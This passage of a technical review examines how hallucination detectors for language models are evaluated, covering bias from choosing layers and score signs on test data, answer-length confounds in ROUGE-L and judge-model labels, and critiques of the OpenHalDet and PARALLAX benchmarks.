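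They then proposed a rule based on the first peak in intrinsic dimension. For each answer's hidden state, the rule compares the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ to the nearest and second-nearest other answers. In $d$ dimensions, the ratio of these distances follows

$$P\left(\frac{r_2}{r_1} > x\right) = x^{-d}$$

The estimated dimension often peaks in the middle layers and again, usually higher, near the output. The rule selects the layer at the first peak, skipping any peak that is soon followed by a steady climb to a higher value. Across the tests, the selected layer was the best or nearly as good.

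The rule needs a pool of answers but no labels. However, Wang, Cao and colleagues devised it after examining these curves, so tests on new models would be more convincing. They also tested it with trained classifiers, and a layer that works well for a classifier may not work well for a log-determinant.

The choice of token can involve labels even more directly. Wang, Cao and colleagues review earlier work that found hidden states were most informative at the "exact answer" token, such as the name in a longer sentence. Finding that token requires the reference answer or another language model. They instead use the last token of the first sentence, which requires neither. This improved every detector they tested, probably because models often repeat themselves or drift off topic later in an answer.

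Published accounts disagree about the sign of the Attention Score. In an example from Sriramanan and colleagues, the average log self-attention was higher over a false title (−5.42) than over the true one (−5.85). Yeats and colleagues also associate hallucinations with higher scores, but Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz describe the original finding as associating them with lower scores. The sign can also vary for perplexity. Sriramanan and colleagues found that high perplexity indicated wrong relations but low perplexity indicated wrong entities, and they recommend considering both signs.

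### The size of the bias

Suppose a score carries no information about whether answers are true. With $n_1$ correct and $n_2$ hallucinated answers, its AUROC averages 0.5, with a standard error of

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{n_1+n_2+1}{12\,n_1n_2}}$$

With 100 answers of each kind, this is 0.041. If a researcher computes the score at 32 layers and the results are independent, the best will be about 2.07 standard errors above the mean, because that is the average maximum of 32 independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The reported AUROC would then average

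$$0.5 + 2.07 \times 0.041 \approx 0.585$$

for a score that is useless at every layer.

Neighbouring layers in a real model have similar hidden states, because each layer adds to the state it receives. A chance result that favours one layer therefore tends to favour the next, so the researcher effectively has fewer than 32 independent tries, which reduces the bias. Choosing the sign freely increases the bias, because an AUROC of 0.42 becomes 0.58 when the sign is flipped. The table gives the average best AUROC for a useless score, assuming every pair of layers has the same correlation.

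| Correlation between layers | Sign fixed in advance | Sign chosen afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.585 | 0.596 |
| 0.5 | 0.560 | 0.584 |
| 0.9 | 0.527 | 0.558 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.533 |

When the layers are independent, choosing the sign adds only 0.011, because the best of 32 tries is already high. When the layers have a correlation of 0.9, choosing the sign adds 0.031, more than choosing the layer does.

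Adding more settings raises the bias slowly. Ten values of a second setting, such as the D-Score's $\tau$, would give 320 combinations, and the best of 320 independent results would average about 0.62. The number of answers has a larger effect, since quadrupling it halves the bias. Choosing a threshold on the test data inflates accuracy in the same way. With 100 answers of each kind, a useless score averages about 54% accuracy at its best threshold.

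Sriramanan and colleagues took 167 passages of each kind from FAVA. With a sample of that size, the best of 32 independent layers with no predictive value would have an average AUROC of 0.565. The Attention Score's 0.723 is far higher, so the choice of layer cannot explain it, though the true figure for a layer fixed in advance may be somewhat lower. The Hidden Score's 0.584 is much closer to 0.565, but it varies little between layers. This suggests that the layers' scores are highly correlated, in which case choosing the best layer would raise the AUROC by only about 0.02.

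The results for single types of error are less secure. For wrong relations, the AUROCs are consistent with a sample of 25 passages with the error and 25 without. On a sample of that size, the best of 32 independent layers with no predictive value would average an AUROC of 0.67, higher than both the Hidden Score's 0.587 and the Attention Score's 0.643. For invented things, with 60 passages of each kind, the best such layer would average 0.61, well below the Hidden Score's 0.805.

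### Labels for choosing and labels for training

Choosing a layer may take far fewer labels than training a probe, which has to fit thousands of weights. Sriramanan and colleagues plotted each layer's AUROC using 5, 20 and 50 pairs of passages, and found that the general pattern already resembled the full dataset's. For the Attention Score, layers 19 to 23 were close to the best.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The small samples come from the dataset they are compared with, so some agreement is inevitable. The estimates are also noisy, since the AUROC of a useless score has a standard error of 0.19 with 5 pairs. Comparisons between layers are more precise because every layer processes the same passages, but 5 pairs are too few to distinguish reliably between layers of similar quality.

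Choosing the sign should take fewer labels than choosing the layer or token. Khazem describes the direction of the label-free Free-Energy score as a single bit of calibration for each task. A weaker score needs more labelled answers to determine this bit. Suppose the scores of correct and hallucinated answers follow normal distributions with the same spread, and the user compares the two averages. Getting the sign right 95% of the time then takes about 9 answers of each kind at an AUROC of 0.71, the mean that Khazem reports. It takes about 42 of each kind at 0.60 and 171 at 0.55. Finding the sign of a weak score can therefore take as many labels as training a small probe.

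In a fair comparison, the probe gets the same labels as the score. Bazarova and colleagues made this comparison on Llama 2-13B by training a linear probe on 100 labelled answers.

| Method | Use of the 100 labels | RAGTruth questions | RAGTruth summaries | CoQA | SQuAD | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOHA | Choosing heads | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Linear probe | Training | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
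| HaloScope | Choosing settings | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Entropy of token probabilities | None | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.59 |

TOHA beat the probe on all five datasets, so choosing heads was the better use of the labels here. The largest differences are on CoQA and SQuAD, where the labelling rules probably favour a detector based on copying. HaloScope did worse than the probe on every dataset, by 0.03 to 0.23, although it also learned from unlabelled answers. The probe was never more than 0.02 better than the entropy baseline, which uses no labels.

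The heads TOHA selects also transfer to some extent. When Bazarova and colleagues chose heads on one dataset and tested them on another, the AUROCs for the news summaries and XSum did not differ significantly from those with heads chosen on the same dataset. But each average came from only five runs, so the significance test could easily have missed a moderate drop. Heads chosen by other attention statistics, such as entropy, transferred poorly from the RAGTruth questions to CoQA.

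Sriramanan and colleagues also trained classifiers on Llama 2-7B's hidden states for roughly 220 labelled FAVA passages. These reached AUROCs of only 0.558 at layer 20 and 0.565 at layer 30, far below the Attention Score. The comparison somewhat favours the Attention Score, because its layer was the best of 32 on the test data. A different classifier might also have done better. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) argues that logistic regression with a penalty on large weights makes much of the complexity of other probes unnecessary. This penalty matters most when a probe has thousands of inputs and few training examples.

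Probes can do much better with other inputs. Khazem trained a logistic regression on Free-Energy features from 100 labelled HaluEval answers and reached 0.84, compared with 0.86 for the full training set. HaluEval was the easiest of the six datasets for this probe, so 100 labels may give worse results on the others. Still, if someone has already labelled answers to find the sign of the label-free score, it is worth checking whether a probe trained on those answers works better.

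### Reporting results without the bias

Researchers can avoid most of these problems with a few rules:

1. Fix the layer in advance as a fraction of the model's depth. Half depth means layer 16 of 32 or 40 of 80. The layer 20 that Sriramanan and colleagues recommend for Llama 2-7B would become layer 50 of 80, and it needs testing on data other than FAVA, which helped to suggest it. A fixed depth will sometimes give a lower AUROC, but a user without labels cannot count on the higher one.
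2. State before the test whether high or low values indicate hallucination, and report an AUROC below 0.5 as it is.
3. If labels decide anything, use separate answers for the test, and report how many labels the choice took and how many settings were tried. In *PARALLAX* (2026), a comparison of detectors on twelve models, the researchers fixed all the probes' settings before they accessed the test data from RAGTruth and HaluBench.
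4. Give every baseline the same labels and the same freedom to choose. This includes probes, since an ablation in *PARALLAX* identified the choice of upper layers as the main reason for their performance.
5. Show the results for all layers. If only the best layer is available, shuffle the correctness labels at random, repeat the whole search and record the best AUROC. A thousand repetitions show what a useless score would achieve with the same layers, signs and settings, without any assumption about how strongly the layers are correlated. The scores themselves do not change, so this requires no further runs of the model.

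## Answer length and correctness labels in evaluation

A score with a fixed layer and sign can still reach a high AUROC just by measuring answer length, because both the score and the correctness label can depend on length. Many scores computed over tokens rise or fall with the number of tokens, and labels based on word overlap mark long answers as wrong whether or not they are true.

### How token-based scores depend on length

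The effective rank of $m$ token states can be as high as $m$, so longer answers can have higher values. Real hidden states share an offset, which makes the effective rank grow more slowly than $m$, so dividing by $m$ gives a value that falls with length instead of staying at 1. The table uses an offset 0.6 times the size of each token's own variation, the rough estimate given earlier for Llama 3-8B's last layer.

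| Tokens | Effective rank | Effective rank per token |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.1 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 50.9 | 0.51 |
| 200 | 86.0 | 0.43 |

The effective rank rises with length, while the rank per token falls. For long texts in this example, the effective rank grows roughly as $m^{0.74}$, so dividing by $m$ leaves a factor of about $m^{-0.26}$. Dividing by $m$ removes the effect of length completely only if the score is proportional to $m$. Dahlem and colleagues found a similar problem with GPT-2. Their second-eigenvalue feature had a correlation of 0.78 with length, which became −0.61 after they divided the feature by $\sqrt{m}$.

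The Hidden Score already divides by $m$, but a shared offset still adds a term that shrinks as the text gets longer. LapEigvals is harder to correct for length. If every token spreads its attention evenly, the middle token's Laplacian eigenvalue is −0.006 in a text of 100 tokens and −0.0006 in one of 1,000. Multiplying by $m$ would remove this difference but create one for the first token, whose eigenvalue is close to −1 at both lengths.

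EigenScore depends on answer length, even though length isn't in its formula, because the score largely counts distinct wordings and long answers seldom repeat word for word. If a model reproduces each token of an earlier answer with probability 0.98, it repeats a 10-token answer word for word 82% of the time and a 100-token answer 13% of the time.

### How word-overlap labels depend on length

ROUGE-L compares an answer of $n$ words with a reference of $r$ words. If their longest common subsequence has $\ell$ words, the precision is $\ell/n$, the recall is $\ell/r$, and the usual score is the harmonic mean of the two:

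$$F_1 = \frac{2\ell}{n+r}$$

*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written. The reference answer is "1813", and the model replies with a 12-word sentence that names Jane Austen and ends in "published in 1813". Only one word matches the reference, so the reply scores 2/13.

| Answer | True? | Words | ROUGE-L | Label at a threshold of 0.3 |
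|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1813 | Yes | 1 | 1.00 | Correct |
| Published in 1813 | Yes | 3 | 0.50 | Correct |
| The full sentence about Jane Austen | Yes | 12 | 0.15 | Hallucination |
| 23 episodes | No | 2 | 0.50 | Correct |

An answer that contains the whole reference passes a ROUGE-L threshold $t$ only if it is at most $2/t - 1$ times as long as the reference. This limit is 5.7 times the reference's length at a threshold of 0.3, 3 times at 0.5 and 1.9 times at 0.7. Chen and colleagues found that stricter thresholds favoured EigenScore over lexical similarity, and the tighter length limit may be part of the reason.

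### When the score and the label share a bias

Suppose a test set contains equal numbers of four kinds of answer: short and true, long and true, short and false, and long and false. Length is unrelated to truth in this set, so a detector that only measures length has an AUROC of 0.5. Now suppose the labels come from word overlap, and only the short true answers are labeled correct while the other three kinds are labeled hallucinations. Two of those three are longer than the correct answers and one is the same length, so the same detector's AUROC rises to 2.5/3, or 0.83.

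Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, prove that such shared bias differs from ordinary label noise. Let $A$ be a detector's true AUROC, $a$ the share of answers labelled correct that really are correct, and $b$ the share of answers labelled wrong that really are wrong. If the labelling errors are independent of the detector's score once the truth is known, their result simplifies to

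$$A_{\text{measured}} = 0.5 + (a + b - 1)(A - 0.5)$$

With $a = b = 0.9$, a true AUROC of 0.80 appears as 0.74. Noise of this kind shrinks every detector's distance from 0.5 by the same factor, so the ranking of detectors stays the same as long as $a + b$ exceeds 1. If the label errors depend on something that also affects the score, such as length, they favour some detectors over others, and more test data does not remove this bias.

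Santilli and colleagues compared eight uncertainty methods under seven ways of labelling answers, using four models and four question sets. Token count and character count did well under labels based on word overlap or embedding similarity, but ranked last when language models judged correctness.

HIDE probably benefits from this kind of bias, because its score depends almost entirely on the number of selected tokens. Long answers tend to get low scores, which count as evidence of hallucination, and also tend to fail the exact match with the reference that Chatterjee and colleagues required.

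### *The Illusion of Progress*

Janiak and colleagues tested how much the choice of labels had inflated published results. They used Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct on 3,610 questions from Natural Questions, 3,842 from TriviaQA and 4,150 from SQuAD, leaving out SQuAD's passages. The prompt asked for answers "as briefly as possible", and one version added five example questions with short answers. For each question, they sampled and labelled one answer at temperature 0.1, and sampled ten more at temperature 1 for the detectors that need several.

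Each answer received two labels. The first was "correct" if the answer's ROUGE-L score was at least 0.3. For the second, GPT-4o-mini compared the answer with the reference answer and labelled it correct, incorrect or a refusal. Refusals counted as hallucinations.

To check the labels, three people judged each of 200 Mistral answers to questions from Natural Questions. The sample deliberately included many answers on which ROUGE-L and GPT-4o-mini disagreed. The three judges found 130 answers correct and 70 wrong. The counts below follow from the published precision and recall.

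| Label source | Answers marked wrong | Of these, correct according to people | Wrong answers missed | Cohen's kappa with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 167 | 100 | 3 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 91 | 24 | 3 | 0.72 |

ROUGE-L thus rejects nearly all the wrong answers but also most of the right ones. The way these answers were selected makes it look worse than it would on a random sample. But across all of Mistral's zero-shot answers to Natural Questions, ROUGE-L accepted 7.8% and GPT-4o-mini accepted 39.0%, so ROUGE-L rejected at least four-fifths of the answers that GPT-4o-mini accepted.

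The next table gives AUROCs averaged over the three question sets, first with ROUGE-L labels and then with GPT-4o-mini labels. The scores in the last three rows use only length. They are the token count of the labelled answer, and the mean and standard deviation of the token counts of the ten samples.

| Detector | Llama, no examples | Mistral, no examples | Llama, five examples | Mistral, five examples |
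|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 / 0.725 | 0.737 / 0.570 | 0.783 / 0.784 | 0.777 / 0.635 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.547 / 0.617 | 0.679 / 0.633 | 0.738 / 0.759 | 0.754 / 0.659 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 / 0.760 | 0.782 / 0.712 | 0.742 / 0.773 | 0.750 / 0.732 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 / 0.686 | 0.817 / 0.656 | 0.761 / 0.746 | 0.760 / 0.694 |
| Effective rank | 0.765 / 0.638 | 0.765 / 0.611 | 0.707 / 0.678 | 0.830 / 0.697 |
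| Hidden Score | 0.545 / 0.520 | 0.678 / 0.544 | 0.659 / 0.648 | 0.679 / 0.641 |
| Answer length | 0.790 / 0.643 | 0.908 / 0.644 | 0.692 / 0.671 | 0.865 / 0.693 |
| Mean length | 0.780 / 0.680 | 0.864 / 0.645 | 0.731 / 0.721 | 0.821 / 0.713 |
| Spread of lengths | 0.711 / 0.675 | 0.556 / 0.530 | 0.755 / 0.751 | 0.634 / 0.610 |

With ROUGE-L labels and no examples, answer length had a higher average score than every real detector for both models. Its score also fell the most when a judge's labels replaced ROUGE-L, from 0.908 to 0.644 with Mistral. Without examples, the same change lowered the scores of EigenScore and effective rank by 0.08 to 0.16, and semantic entropy's by less. With Llama, perplexity and both entropy measures scored slightly higher under the judge's labels.

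The paper's headline figures are for Mistral on Natural Questions, where it reports that AUROC falls by 45.9% for perplexity (0.852 to 0.584) and 30.4% for EigenScore (0.873 to 0.669). These percentages divide the drop by the lower value. As a share of the original AUROC, the drops are 31% and 23%.

ROUGE-L's labeling errors must correlate with the detector scores. With Mistral and no examples in the prompt, all six detectors had higher average AUROCs under ROUGE-L than under GPT-4o-mini. Independent errors would have lowered AUROCs more under ROUGE-L, because the factor $a + b - 1$ is 0.31 for ROUGE-L and 0.71 for GPT-4o-mini in the sample that people checked.

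Answer length is the most likely link between the scores and the correctness labels. EigenScore's correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, and effective rank's was 0.76 and 0.80. The correlations were lower for semantic entropy (0.44 and 0.63) and the Hidden Score (−0.19 and 0.31). Mistral's answers of more than 100 tokens consistently scored below the ROUGE-L threshold for correctness, whether or not they were true, because the formula requires a 100-word answer to share at least 18 words with the reference to reach 0.3.

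The five examples reduced the gap between the two kinds of label for most detectors, probably because they taught the models to answer in the reference's format. With Mistral on Natural Questions, they raised accuracy as measured by ROUGE-L from 7.8% to 20.9%, although accuracy as judged by GPT-4o-mini fell slightly, from 39.0% to 35.8%.

In another test, Janiak and colleagues repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers, which added length but no content. On Natural Questions, the AUROC rose from 0.852 to 0.935 after one repetition and to 0.964 after four. They do not say which detector produced these figures.

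With GPT-4o-mini labels, the spectral scores were often little or no better than answer length. The Hidden Score did worse than length in all four columns, and effective rank was never more than 0.007 better. EigenScore beat length by 0.04 and 0.08 with Llama, but by only 0.01 and 0.001 with Mistral. Semantic entropy had a higher average than every length measure in all four columns, so the paper's statement that length can rival semantic entropy holds only for some individual datasets.

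None of the published AUROCs is below 0.5, even for scores that carry almost no information. This suggests that whether high or low values counted as a sign of hallucination could vary from case to case. The effective rank results also suggest this. Janiak and colleagues expected low values to indicate hallucination, but effective rank rises with length, so it would match the ROUGE-L labels this well only if high values were taken to indicate hallucination. If the direction did vary, the judge-label results slightly overstate how well the weakest detectors perform.

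### Length as a real signal

Length still predicted errors under GPT-4o-mini's labels, with an average AUROC of 0.64 to 0.69. Janiak and colleagues suggest that a model elaborates to keep a wrong answer coherent, and that early mistakes lead to further ones. Longer answers are also more likely to be labeled hallucinated when a single error is enough for that label. If each sentence independently has a 5% chance of containing an error, a ten-sentence answer has about a 40% chance of containing at least one.

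Some of the signal for Llama may come from refusals. With five examples, about 27% of its "hallucinated" answers on Natural Questions and SQuAD were refusals. These are often whole sentences and so longer than correct answers, which may be one or two words. A refusal makes no false statement about the subject, so detecting one is not the same as detecting a hallucination. Mistral refused far less often, yet length predicted its errors about as well as Llama's.

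How well length predicts hallucination also varies between tasks. *HalluCXR* (2026), a benchmark of models that interpret chest X-rays, reports an AUROC of 0.782 for length alone, but 0.449 on narrowly targeted questions, whose answers are all short. In Dahlem and colleagues' data, hallucinated answers are much longer than correct ones on HaluEval (a correlation of 0.70) and slightly shorter on MedHallu (−0.21). Length alone had an AUROC of 0.96 on a sample from HaluEval, so a score with an AUROC of 0.84 there may add nothing to a token count.

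A detector can legitimately use length where length predicts errors. But counting tokens doesn't require access to hidden states, so a spectral score has to improve on the count to be worth the extra computation. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) include the number of generated tokens as a baseline to test whether 46 uncertainty estimators add anything to it.

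### Holding correctness or length fixed

Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, used partial correlation to check whether their score merely tracks length. The score, first-token confidence, measures how strongly a model's probabilities favour one candidate for the first meaningful token of its answer. On 1,000 questions each from PopQA and TriviaQA, more confident first tokens went with shorter answers. Some correlation is inevitable, because correct answers tended to be both shorter and more confident. Partial correlation removes this common cause. If $x$ is the score, $y$ the length and $z$ the correctness label, it is

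$$r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

If correctness has a correlation of 0.6 with the score and −0.25 with answer length, the product of the two correlations is −0.15. A correlation of −0.16 between score and length would then shrink to about −0.01 after controlling for correctness.

| Model | PopQA, before / after | TriviaQA, before / after |
|---|---|---|
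| Llama 3.1-8B | −0.16 / −0.02 | −0.23 / −0.18 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.13 / −0.03 | −0.25 / −0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.14 / −0.04 | −0.11 / −0.05 |

Correctness explains nearly all of the correlation between answer length and the score on PopQA. On TriviaQA, most of the correlation remains for Llama and Mistral after controlling for correctness. Gabriel and Wang list this as a limitation, though length accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the score that correctness leaves unexplained.

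The test covers only linear relationships and depends on the labels. If the labels mark long answers as wrong, controlling for them hides part of the length effect that the test is meant to find. Gabriel and Wang used a judge model, which makes this labeling bias less likely. The test also measures whether the score varies with length among equally correct answers, but a user needs to know whether the score can find errors among answers of equal length.

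Matching answers by length addresses that question directly. In *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?*, Ansari and Agrahari (2026) gave four models questions with retrieved passages and had them write both faithful answers and answers with one unsupported change. They then kept an equal mix of the two within each range of word counts. On the matched answers, length alone had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.53, while perplexity still reached 0.81 to 0.91. But deliberate edits may be easier to detect than natural errors. Perplexity averaged an AUROC of only 0.584 on 875 human-labelled RAGTruth answers that were not matched by length.

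Dahlem and colleagues also divide answers into length groups. Within each group, they subtract the part of the score predicted by a linear fit on length and compute the AUROC. They then average the AUROCs across groups, weighting each by its number of correct–hallucinated pairs. This lowered some AUROCs by up to 0.28. The AUROC of the hidden-state features from *LLM-Check* fell by about 0.09, but in 7 of 11 combinations of model and dataset they were still the best or tied for best, at 0.62 to 0.72 with the labels used to choose the score's sign, so length does not explain all of their signal. Matching by length works poorly when correct and hallucinated answers barely overlap in length. On HaluEval, only a few percent of the shortest quarter of answers are hallucinated, compared with about 99% of the longest quarter.

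*UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025) fits how a score varies with answer length on unlabelled answers and subtracts that trend. Where correctness depends on length, subtracting the whole trend would remove useful information, so the method uses labels to estimate how much of it to keep. A training-free score corrected this way therefore requires labels.

### Errors in judge-model labels

Judge models agree with people more closely than word overlap does, but in Janiak and colleagues' human study, about a quarter of the answers that GPT-4o-mini marked wrong were correct according to people. Janiak and colleagues do not report whether those answers were longer than the others, so some of the remaining link between length and error could come from the judge's errors.

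Santilli and colleagues had four people label each of 450 answers, and found that judge models matched the human labels best. They warn that a judge may respond to vocabulary or style, and that its errors may correlate with a detector's score if the same model produces both the judgments and the score. Gabriel and Wang used Qwen2.5-14B to judge answers from Qwen2.5-7B, and they acknowledge that the judge might favour answers from its own model family. ROUGE-L recall avoids the length penalty because it ignores extra words, but a model can score well on it by listing several answers, one of which is right.

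People can check the test labels even when checking the training labels would be too expensive. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (Vijayvargiya and Lokesh, 2026) studied models that invent details when calling software tools. Its automatic labels matched human judgments 89% of the time, so a human annotator checked every label used for evaluation and corrected any errors.

### Controls to report

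A study of a training-free score should report three controls:

1. A length-only baseline. This should include the token count of the answer and, for methods that sample, the mean and spread of the sampled answers' lengths. The baseline needs the same labels and the same freedom to choose a sign as the score.
2. Results within length-matched groups, with the number of correct and hallucinated answers in each. The unmatched AUROC belongs beside them, because matching also removes whatever length legitimately reveals about errors.
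3. Human-checked labels for a random sample of answers, with the judge's error rate given separately for short and long ones. If the judge rejects 5% of correct short answers and 20% of correct long ones, its labels have the same kind of bias as ROUGE-L, although a smaller one. A sample made up mainly of disagreements between two labelling methods shows how each one fails, but it cannot show how often.

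## Comparison with supervised probes and sampling

Most of the results so far come from papers that introduce a detector and also run the competing detectors. Two benchmarks from 2026 test many detectors under the same set-up. In both, supervised probes rank first, and EigenScore and HaloScope score much lower than in their original papers. Part of that drop comes from how the benchmarks implement the two methods.

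### OpenHalDet

In OpenHalDet, Li and colleagues compared 16 detectors on responses from Llama 3.1-8B, Llama 3.2-3B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B to prompts from 17 datasets. Eight are question-answering datasets, and the others cover mathematics, science, programming, summaries, retrieved documents, tool calls and multilingual reading. GPT-4o-mini labelled the responses, and the researchers excluded refusals. All detectors scored the same stored responses, and the sampling methods used the same five extra answers per prompt. The researchers trained the probes on 60% of each dataset and computed every AUROC on a separate 20%.

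The table shows results for Llama 3.1-8B. The retrieval column is RAGTruth, and SelfCheckGPT is the variant with an inference model.

| Method | Questions | Mathematics | Science | Code | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.760 | 0.783 | 0.645 | 0.638 | 0.708 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.661 | 0.760 | 0.734 | 0.710 | 0.685 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.625 | 0.509 | 0.613 | 0.666 | 0.513 |
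| SelfCheckGPT | 0.737 | 0.810 | 0.526 | 0.554 | 0.713 |
| EigenScore | 0.620 | 0.721 | 0.513 | 0.721 | 0.565 |
| HaloScope | 0.606 | 0.640 | 0.589 | 0.650 | 0.613 |
| SAPLMA | 0.810 | 0.833 | 0.699 | 0.712 | 0.780 |

On questions, perplexity beats EigenScore by 0.14 without any sampling. SAPLMA leads perplexity by 0.15 on TruthfulQA but by only 0.007 on TriviaQA, where both exceed 0.91. The ranking is the same for a much larger model, Llama 3.3-70B. On the seven datasets that Li and colleagues ran with it, SAPLMA averages 0.757, perplexity 0.718 and EigenScore 0.631.

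Code is the exception. EigenScore has the highest AUROC of all 16 detectors on it, but one of the two programming sets, HumanEval, has only 33 test answers. Li and colleagues also choose each score's direction on the test data, so no AUROC can fall below 0.5, and an uninformative score would average about 0.59 on HumanEval. On MBPP, the other programming set, EigenScore reached 0.747 and 0.778 with the two Llama models but only 0.526 and 0.531 with the Qwen models, so its success on code seems specific to the Llama models. The labels may also be weak, because GPT-4o-mini compares each program with a reference solution and the protocol does not include running the code.

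Li and colleagues conclude that access to a model's internals does not guarantee better detection, since their three families of detector (text-only, probability-based and internal) have similar averages. But the internal family mixes methods that learn from labels with methods that barely use them, and the use of labels separates strong detectors from weak ones much better than access to internals does. With Llama 3.1-8B, four of the five probes trained on correctness labels average between 0.757 and 0.784 over all 17 datasets, while EigenScore, HaloScope and CCS average between 0.574 and 0.623. The fifth trained probe, which also uses attention maps, averages only 0.611.

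### How OpenHalDet runs the unsupervised methods

The EigenScore in OpenHalDet differs from Chen and colleagues' original in nearly every setting. Li and colleagues sample five answers at temperature 1.0 instead of ten at 0.5. By default, they also average all tokens in the last layer, the combination that did worse in Chen and colleagues' tests.

HaloScope is also run on the last layer with averaged tokens, although Du and colleagues got their best results from much earlier layers. Its results probably contain a copying error, because the AUROCs for Llama 3.1-8B and Llama 3.2-3B are identical to two decimal places of a percentage on nine of the 17 datasets. This is very unlikely for models with different hidden states.

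Semantic entropy may score poorly on mathematics because of how OpenHalDet weights the sampled answers. OpenHalDet weights each answer by the probability of its whole token sequence. If two long solutions have log-probabilities of −40 and −50, the first gets more than 99.99% of the weight, and the entropy is almost zero even if the solutions disagree. Semantic entropy scores 0.509 on mathematics, while EigenScore and lexical similarity reach 0.721 and 0.747 from the same five samples.

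When the samples' probabilities are missing, the program computes length-normalised entropy from the single original answer, which makes the method equivalent to perplexity. With Qwen3-8B, the two methods have identical AUROCs on 13 of the 17 datasets, so this probably happened on most of them.

These problems make OpenHalDet a poor guide to how well EigenScore, HaloScope or semantic entropy could perform, though it is a better guide to how they perform with default settings.

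### PARALLAX and its text-only control

*PARALLAX* compares 22 detection methods on six corpora of prompts and answers. In four of them (HaluEval, MedHallu, TruthfulQA and a set of legal questions), the prompt contains both a correct and a hallucinated answer. A detector could therefore succeed on these four by picking up differences in wording, whether or not the model's internal states reflect an error.

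To measure this, the paper adds a text-only control. The control represents each answer by its word counts, giving rare words more weight, and computes the cosine similarity between the hallucinated answer and the reference answer. Its AUROC is 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on the legal questions, 0.71 on MedHallu and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. The paper discounts any detector whose AUROC is within 0.05 of the control's.

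The control is hard to interpret. As printed, the formula compares the wrong answer with the right one, which gives one number per question and cannot rank the two answers. If the program instead compares each answer with the reference, the control uses the correct answer, and its success shows only that wrong answers are worded differently from right ones. A rerun provides better evidence of an artifact. DRIFT, a probe that the paper introduces, uses differences between hidden states at four upper layers. It scored 0.96 on the original HaluEval answers but 0.62 when the model wrote its own.

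The prompts in the other two corpora, RAGTruth and HaluBench, do not contain the correct answer. The table shows selected results for Llama 3.3-70B. The variance probe is a classifier trained on how much each hidden-state coordinate varies across ten sampled completions.

| Method | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only control | 0.98 | 0.69 | – | 0.77 |
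| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| DRIFT | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Variance probe | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| HaloScope | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| MIND | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| EigenScore | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Average log-probability | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.56 |

In the paper's main result, on HaluBench with Llama 3.3-70B, the supervised probes SAPLMA and DRIFT reach 0.91 and EigenScore reaches 0.50. The paper also ran SAPLMA on 11 other models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. Across all 12 models, SAPLMA averaged 0.879 on HaluBench and 0.706 on TruthfulQA, while SelfCheckGPT averaged 0.557 and 0.539. The paper tested EigenScore, HaloScope and MIND only on Llama 3.3-70B, so the claim that methods without labels fail on every architecture goes beyond what it tested.

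HaluBench may also contain text artifacts. The control reaches 0.77 there, higher than on TruthfulQA, although one of the paper's diagrams shows it at about 0.50. The probes score 0.91, well above the control, but some of that score could still come from wording. On TruthfulQA, DRIFT is only 0.04 above the control, so its result should not count under the paper's own rule.

### Reading the PARALLAX table

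The table in *PARALLAX* contradicts the text in several places. For example, the text describes HaloScope and MIND as near chance on HaluBench, but both score 0.67 in the table. Even if those scores come from only the held-out fifth of the data (100 answers), 0.67 is about three standard errors above chance.

The text also reports scores between 0.43 and 0.57 for every method on RAGTruth and concludes that the corpus is unsolved, but the variance probe scores 0.78. If that figure is right, the conclusion is wrong, and the best method on RAGTruth measures spread across sampled answers, as EigenScore does. The variance probe has the advantage of learning from labels which coordinates matter.

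Its 0.27 on TruthfulQA is also odd. The paper attributes this to models repeating popular myths confidently, so that false answers show little variance and the signal is inverted. But a probe trained on labels should learn the right direction, so the way the paper split the data is a more likely cause. Each TruthfulQA question appears twice, once with a true answer and once with a false one, and the paper balanced the split by label without keeping the pairs together. Both copies have the same variance pattern because the sampled completions depend only on the question. A probe that memorises this pattern as "true" from the training copy will therefore also label the false copy in the test set "true".

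The same pairing affects EigenScore, which does not use the supplied answer. If every question appears with one true and one false answer, any score computed from the question alone has the same distribution in both classes, so its AUROC is 0.5 apart from noise.

Another possible reason for the four values of 0.50 is that, according to an appendix, the model always chose the most likely token. Ten answers produced this way would be identical, so EigenScore would have no differences to measure. But the variance probe would have had no differences to use either, and it scored 0.82 on HaluBench. The appendix is therefore wrong or incomplete, and these results are weak evidence of how well EigenScore works.

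The implementations also differ from the original methods. The paper's version of HaloScope uses reconstruction error, which measures how much of a hidden state the leading directions fail to capture. This is the opposite of the original score, which measures the projection onto those directions. The paper's version of MIND takes its training labels from the model's entropy instead of from Wikipedia. The paper's conclusions about HaloScope and MIND therefore apply to these modified versions.

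### First-token confidence

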